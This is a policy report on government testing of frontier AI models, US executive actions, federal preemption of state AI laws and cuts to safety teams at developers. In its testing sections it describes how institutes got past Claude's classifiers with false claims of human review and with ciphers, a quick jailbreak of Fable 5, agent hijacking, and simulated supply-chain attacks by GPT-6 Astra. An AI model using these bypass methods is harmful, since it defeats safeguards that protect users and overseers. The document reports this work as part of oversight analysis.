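If a developer refuses access, an institute can still test the released product as an ordinary customer, or download the weights if the developer publishes them, as the US center did in 2025 with DeepSeek's models. But it can't examine a closed model before release or see what the model does without its safeguards.

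### Tests that changed a safeguard

The best-documented successes date from 2025. In July that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The US center found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers had thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but the center's staff combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

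The UK institute tried to break the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed some of its software, its enforcement rules or the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

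Anthropic let both institutes attack the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The institutes got past early versions by falsely telling the system that a human had already reviewed a request, and by disguising harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards in response to the second method, because blocking one cipher would have left the others working.

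These accounts come mainly from the companies, which could choose what to publish, but they are specific enough to show that the institutes found problems the developers had missed. In all three cases, the developer also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since no company wants criminals taking over its customers' computers. None of the accounts describes an institute stopping a release that executives wanted.

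### Late access and missed promises

At Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their most powerful models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only main developer to have given the UK institute any early access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected that companies couldn't satisfy separate requirements in every country. That would be a fair complaint if dozens of governments wanted their own tests, but at the time only a couple did.

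Google DeepMind later fell short too. It shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after releasing it in March 2025, TIME reported that August. It also took weeks to publish details of its safety testing. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in their assessments. Several signatories had published no framework by the deadline. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and missed that date as well.

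Nobody could fine these companies, and the criticism they received didn't last long. The commitments had more effect as a model for legislation. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 now attach penalties to similar commitments.

Meta still had no testing agreement with the US government in June 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was publicly urging the company to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. By then developers had more to fear from the government than embarrassment, because it had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

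### What the White House asked for

In May 2026, the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then called off the ceremony. The order claimed no mandatory authority over developers, but Frazier and Rozenshtein write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that it "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". The president signed a revised version on June 2. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30.

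*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government early access to those models and help it choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get access next.

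Participation is voluntary for developers. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that part authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer could cooperate fully without ever discussing biological weapons with the government.

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret on September 10, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons not to publish a test of hacking ability, because developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. But most safety staff can't cite a classified threshold in a meeting, and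 may not know whether their own model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

After the summer's break-ins, the White House asked for more promises. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, accept independent assessments, and have a board-level committee review reports on the company's controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but Duball notes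 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce them.

The promise to empower oversight staff is close to what a safety team would ask for. It may also have more legal force than the White House intended, because California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over misleading statements about safety. If a company signs a public pledge and ignores it, he or another state could cite the pledge in a similar suit.

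The US center has been in no condition to check compliance. One director lasted days in April, and another, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on models. Under a plan first reported by The Information, three of the center's senior officials would report to two White House officials (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some observers told the Associated Press that this could bring the center more money and prominence, while critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress the center's findings.

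The president has also set up a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders but no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in the second week of June 2026. It was a restricted version of Mythos 5, a model so good at cyberattacks that the company gave few people access. On June 9, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's team for attacking safeguards, said the team had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards, "within a few hours of access". After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks in which the model took several harmful actions in a row. Davies also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any harmful request (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

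On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

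It isn't clear that the UK institute's finding played any part. The Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

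The controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models had been offline for nearly three weeks. If a similar order cut OpenAI's revenue by a sixth for 18 days, the company would lose about $410 million, slightly more than the maximum AI Act fine based on its 2025 revenue.

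This is probably the most credible threat that any government has made to a frontier developer since 2023. Sam Altman seems to have taken it seriously. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and when it announced the release in July, Altman told CNBC that a company should be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. An employee who wants another week to try to break a model's safeguards can now remind managers what happened to Fable 5.

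However, the employee can't tell them what would satisfy the government. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is worse than an open one because outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe again. Londoño writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, but the liberal Center for American Progress makes a similar complaint about "de facto" licensing and wants Congress to replace it with clear procedures. Anthropic had also said that officials tested the model before release and assured the company it was safe; if so, passing a voluntary test did not protect the company.

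Vague law helped chief privacy officers, but the FTC published its orders, so lawyers could study them. The Commerce Department left no comparable record, and Anthropic got the controls lifted partly through private negotiations. Executives facing this uncertainty may decide they need better contacts in Washington more than a larger safety team.

### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The British institute has kept publishing, and its recent work shows how much a tester can learn when a developer cooperates. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, but it failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, and the institute found that it could complete both. With access to only the first version, the institute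 would have underestimated the model.

The institute next worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to build harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 each.

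The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. OpenAI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't simply ask ChatGPT to do the same. But disabling the safeguards makes the test more informative about the danger if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyberattacks if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported that rating for both models. In September it had also found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in 29.2% of certain simulations, creating fake identities and adding malicious code to imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

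Both models were already on sale when the Zero Energy results came out. The institute couldn't have kept them off the market even if it had thought their safeguards too weak.

### Whether powers would cost them access

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that developers are open with the institutes because the institutes can't punish them. A company that hands over a model without safeguards helps outsiders produce alarming results about it. If each result could lead to a fine, lawyers would want to approve every file and conversation. The institutes can also recruit researchers who would rather attack models than write enforcement notices. For the United States, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) also argues that the administration lacks the legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting, but could arrange voluntary tests under its agencies' existing powers.

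The access OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes supports this argument. The EU AI Office has stronger formal powers but hasn't announced an evaluation of its own.

Critics reply that a developer can stop cooperating when cooperation becomes inconvenient, which is also when an outside test would be most useful. Google was late in giving access to Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was racing OpenAI. OpenAI lost little by letting the UK institute confirm a "Critical" rating it had already given its own model. A finding that contradicted the company just before a major launch would test the relationship more, and the institute would know that it might lose access to the next model if it published the finding.

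The voluntary approach also doesn't guarantee candour, as the AI Office found during its year without the power to fine.

A government could separate testing from enforcement, as aviation separates accident investigators from regulators. The law would guarantee an AI institute access and leave penalties to another agency. Safety staff could then tell a manager that government testing would happen whether or not the launch schedule allowed time for it.

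### How a finding can still hurt

Publicity is the institutes' most direct way to put pressure on developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice put more pressure on potential victims than on OpenAI. A published finding can also worry a developer's business customers, but some will think a model that beats the hardest cyber test is a good product.

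Governments also buy AI models, and could refuse to buy one that does badly in an institute's tests. There is no public example of either government doing this to a frontier developer. But in the most prominent use of American purchasing power, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A safety team at another developer could reasonably conclude that strict limits might lose the company government contracts.

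An institute's findings could have the most effect if they reached a regulator with enforcement powers. The European Commission could read the UK institute's report on Astra and ask OpenAI what it had done about the results. In California, an institute's published account could show that a developer's transparency report falsely described outside testing. By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly based a case against a frontier developer on an institute's tests. But a regulator could act on outside findings quickly. In the Fable 5 episode, the Commerce Department acted within days of outsiders reporting a jailbreak.

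### The British law that hasn't arrived

Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute independent of ministers. The government then postponed the bill, at first reportedly to align with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

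A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had since indicated that international principles should come first. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement covering human control, incident disclosure and independent checks. Parliament would consider a British bill only after countries had negotiated that agreement, so developers are unlikely to face a legal duty to give the institute access before 2028.

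## Federal attempts to override state AI law

In the United States, the binding safety rules written for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. None of these attempts had succeeded by early December 2026, but a developer deciding how much to spend on complying with California's SB 53 has to allow for the chance that a later attempt will succeed.

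### Why a president can't cancel a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt a state statute by passing one of its own. Some federal statutes contain a clause listing the state laws they override. Without such a clause, a court can still set a state law aside if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if Congress has reserved the whole subject for federal regulation. Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier models, so there is currently little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with.

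An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not itself stop California from enforcing SB 53. The president can attach conditions to some federal grants, have the Justice Department sue a state, or ask an agency to write a regulation that overrides state law. But a lawsuit succeeds only if a judge agrees, and an agency can write such a regulation only if Congress has given it authority over the subject.

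### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision, a ten-year moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI, without putting any federal rules in their place. Senators negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed, and in July they voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. California's legislature passed SB 53 two months later.

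Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. House leaders hoped to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes, but they left it out of the final text in early December.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose part of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

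The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. This has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't regulate what a model tells its users. The order told the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees telephone networks and broadcasting, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard could displace much of SB 53, but Congress probably never gave the commission power over AI models.

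The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). Its first target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. This was the only state AI law that Trump's order named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and two weeks later the department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The court allowed it to join (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). *US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown* (Whitford, 2026) called the intervention the department's first concrete step under the order.

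Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 2 Colorado legislators introduced a weaker bill without the mandatory bias audits, and it has since replaced the original law. The lawsuit may only have sped up the change, because legislators had already tried twice to rewrite the law (AI Law Wiki, *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026*, 2026). Even so, Colorado gave up much of what the federal government objected to before any judge ruled the law unconstitutional.

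The task force does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. Its equal protection argument wouldn't apply to SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination. The department could argue instead that the act burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win. In 2023 it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A developer might have a better chance of winning by arguing that SB 53 violates free speech by forcing it to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

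In May, the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous state AI laws, two months after the deadline, according to Jenner & Block. California therefore had no official notice of whether SB 53 was on the list.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, and hire licensed independent verification organisations to judge whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

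Under the draft, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says this would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure". The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the US testing center, several times its current budget.

In exchange, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

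Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the override would reach well beyond those three laws, because courts consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which Congress had barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the override might block a state law protecting children from chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

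Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had introduced, but that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override of state law. He also criticised the draft's whistleblower protections, which covered employees who reported a violation of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower override, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supported the revised bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the new bill dropped the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it.

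The bill would not override general law, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could continue. It would probably also leave SB 53's whistleblower protections in place, since an employee's report to the authorities doesn't fall into any of the three areas. Safety staff would need those protections, because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* both object to this omission. The latter points out that the bill lets anyone report an incident confidentially but doesn't stop an employer from firing them for it.

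The bill doesn't define "new", so its effect on the rest of SB 53 isn't entirely clear. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws, which might suggest that existing ones survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If a court accepted that reading, the states could lose the power to enforce their framework rules as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and in the meantime a safety researcher might be unable to cite either the state rules or a federal framework.

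After that year, the researcher would be better off in several ways than under SB 53. A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce.

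Penalties would also grow with each day of delay. A developer that failed to publish a required document for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, or about 18 hours of OpenAI's revenue. SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for daily increases.

Verifiers would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it first appears, because a company that expects its next model to cure diseases could cite that hope to justify a great deal of danger. Safety staff who disagreed would have to argue about the benefits as well as the risks.

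Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in development or used only inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The maximum fine for disobeying would be $10 million a day for each violation. OpenAI earns that much in under two hours, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to switch off a profitable model. But anyone who willfully disobeyed could also go to prison for up to ten years.

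The bill would require each order to state the conditions for lifting it. The Commerce Department never publicly disclosed the conditions for lifting the export controls that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June. The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Executives would know what kind of order to expect, and safety staff could tell them how to avoid one.

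### The Senate draft

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators were discussing a bill in September that would override state AI laws. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their most advanced models. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

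A duty of care could help safety staff with risks that no legislator had listed, as California's general laws do. Its value would depend on how precisely the bill defined the duty and who tested the models. Republican John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have, and had published no text. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

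| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws, for ten years and later five | Nothing | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers | A discussion draft, partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
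| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced in the House and sent to committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Under negotiation in September, with no public text |

### How a possible override affects spending on compliance

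Suppose a developer is considering a $30 million testing and monitoring program to comply with a state law. Without the program, its executives expect a 25% chance of a $200 million penalty. The expected penalty is $50 million, so they should pay for the program. (These figures are invented.)

If they think there is a 50% chance that Congress will override the law before the state can collect, the expected penalty falls from $50 million to $25 million, which is less than the $30 million the program costs. The break-even chance of an override is 40%, at which the expected penalty equals the cost of the program.

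Delay makes this worse. If the penalty would come in three years and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the original $50 million is worth about $37.6 million today. A 20% chance of an override is then roughly enough to make the program a bad investment. Executives who expect Congress to decide within a year can also postpone the program, pay for it only if the law survives, and accept the risk of penalties for that year.

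But it matters a great deal whether Congress would replace the state law with something similar. The next table ignores the delay and assumes any federal replacement would require the same program, with the same penalty and chance of enforcement.

| What executives expect | Chance that a law still requires the program | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state law will survive | 100% | $50 million | Pay for the program |
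| 50% chance of an override, with nothing in its place | 50% | $25 million | Don't pay |
| 50% chance of an override, with a federal replacement in four cases out of five | 90% | $45 million | Pay for the program |

The 2025 moratorium was therefore a bigger threat to safety staff's budgets than the 2026 bills, though all of them would take power from the states. A safety researcher who asks for money to test models for loss of control can now argue that both California and the FRONTIER Act would require much the same work. The argument is weaker for work that only one state requires.

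The possibility of a federal override hardly matters for SB 53, because the law's penalties are so small. It matters much more for California's proposals of November 2026. Compulsory verification would require developers to give outsiders access and prepare records for them, and a company that expects Congress to forbid state audits has little reason to start preparing early. The FRONTIER Act might not block the proposed state power to shut down a dangerous model, because that power doesn't concern transparency, auditing or reporting.

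### The case for one national standard

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to replace what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork" with one set of rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Built In cites a count of more than 100 AI laws passed in 38 states in the first half of 2025. A small company that sells software nationally could spend a large share of its budget working out which laws apply.

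This argument is weaker for frontier developers, because the three state laws on frontier models closely resemble one another and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue can afford lawyers to deal with the differences.

The better argument is that the federal government can do things a state can't. Bullock argues that Commerce has decades of experience writing complex regulations and could set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write rules to keep the auditor independent. Bullock also thinks that serious national security risks will eventually require federal regulation, and that the government should build expertise before then.

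That expertise is useful only if the officials in charge want to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed sceptical about AI safety concerns. If Congress removed the states' rules and Commerce wrote weak ones, safety staff could lose more than they gained.

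### The case for state law

States have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling". The draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers until the override expired, even if Congress did nothing. Bullock worries most that an override would block the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more dangerous and stricter rules become politically possible.

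The summer's break-ins exposed a gap in California's SB 53, and within four months the governor had proposals to fix it. Those proposals call for independent testing, which the FRONTIER Act would have prevented the state from requiring, although federal officials might have required something similar.

Separate enforcers also make it harder for a developer to escape punishment by winning over one government. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after a change of administration, but California still sued OpenAI. Both House bills keep separate enforcers by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, although under the FRONTIER Act a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case over the same violation.

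Congress could keep this advantage by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as it does with medical privacy. House plans from November 2026 would keep stronger state laws. Developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, but executives could no longer hope that a federal law would let them do less than California requires.

### What developers lobbied for

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but by June 2026 it was asking Congress to adopt similar rules. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation proposed "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI published the blueprint the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. A company that must already comply with SB 53 gives up little by accepting similar rules nationwide, and it gains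 if those rules prevent states from adding stricter ones.

xAI went to court instead, and its lawsuit gave the Justice Department a case to join. Developers and their investors have also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest early effort, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it campaigned for a single national standard. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

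A hundred million dollars would cover a hundred maximum penalties under California's SB 53, so the donors were probably much more worried about what states might pass next than about California's current penalties.

Safety advocates also campaigned. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She and Obernolte introduced a narrower override in July, which suggests that such opposition had some effect.

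### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, though investors had reasons to worry besides safety rules, including possible limits on data centers.

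LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate negotiators face the same deadline, and Thune and Cruz will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

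Democrats don't agree on how much state power to trade away. Three of them sponsored the FRONTIER Act, while a House Democratic commission on AI complained that the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment", as Bullock reports. But a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to cancel state laws without replacing them, the outcome that would have hurt safety staff most. The Justice Department's task force could still sue California over SB 53 without a vote in Congress.

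## What has happened to safety teams inside the companies

OpenAI has closed three safety teams since 2024, and in July 2026 it put its remaining safety staff under an executive who also runs research. A month later it gave safety staff more authority to interrupt a training run. If outside threats were strengthening safety teams, there should be signs of it in their headcount, budgets, reporting lines, power to delay a release and protection from dismissal. On the public record, only the power to delay and the amount of computing used for monitoring have clearly grown, and regulators are probably not the main reason.

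### OpenAI's teams since 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Press reports that month said the team never received the promised computing power. In August a former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that departures had cut the number of people working on the safety of highly capable AI from about 30 to about 16.

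OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned. In early 2026 the company disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Around the same time, it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

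OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain replaced him and reports to Glaese. According to WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that different senior staff are now responsible for different risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

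The case for merging safety with research is reasonable. Chen argued that it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, and Waldman's interviews with engineers showed the problems that can arise when specialists never meet the people building the product. But merging them makes safety staff less independent, because Jain's boss is also responsible for research progress.

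OpenAI made these changes after SB 53 took effect, shortly before the EU could start imposing fines, and while 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over advertising, user data and its internal policies. None of this led OpenAI to give its head of safety a more independent position.

### The other developers

Much less is public about the other companies' teams, and none regularly publishes its safety headcount or budget. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team working on advanced AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for these models applied then, so a safety team can grow quickly without a regulator requiring it.

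Anthropic probably has the strongest reputation for safety among the five. But in February 2026, TIME reported that the company had dropped a central promise of its safety policy, not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, allowed this as long as Anthropic published the change and its reasons. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) blamed competition, because executives fear losing the lead if they show restraint.

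Anthropic also said in November that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Its August risk report described a stronger model that the company didn't plan to release, but this is weak evidence of a safety team's influence. Anthropic said the model was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to sell, and its staff were using the model heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

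Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to product work on generative AI. The standards group Guidelight graded five developers' plans for containing an escaped model and found no evidence that Meta had one, ZURB reports. OpenAI got the highest grade, three out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described how. xAI, now part of SpaceX, started with a small safety team, and CNN reported in January 2026 that several members had left in the weeks before Grok began undressing people in photographs.

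### Who owns the compliance documents

The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 have created new work at the companies, but not necessarily for safety staff. The best public evidence is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with both. Several people may propose changes to it, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, but the legal department runs the process and decides which changes are necessary.

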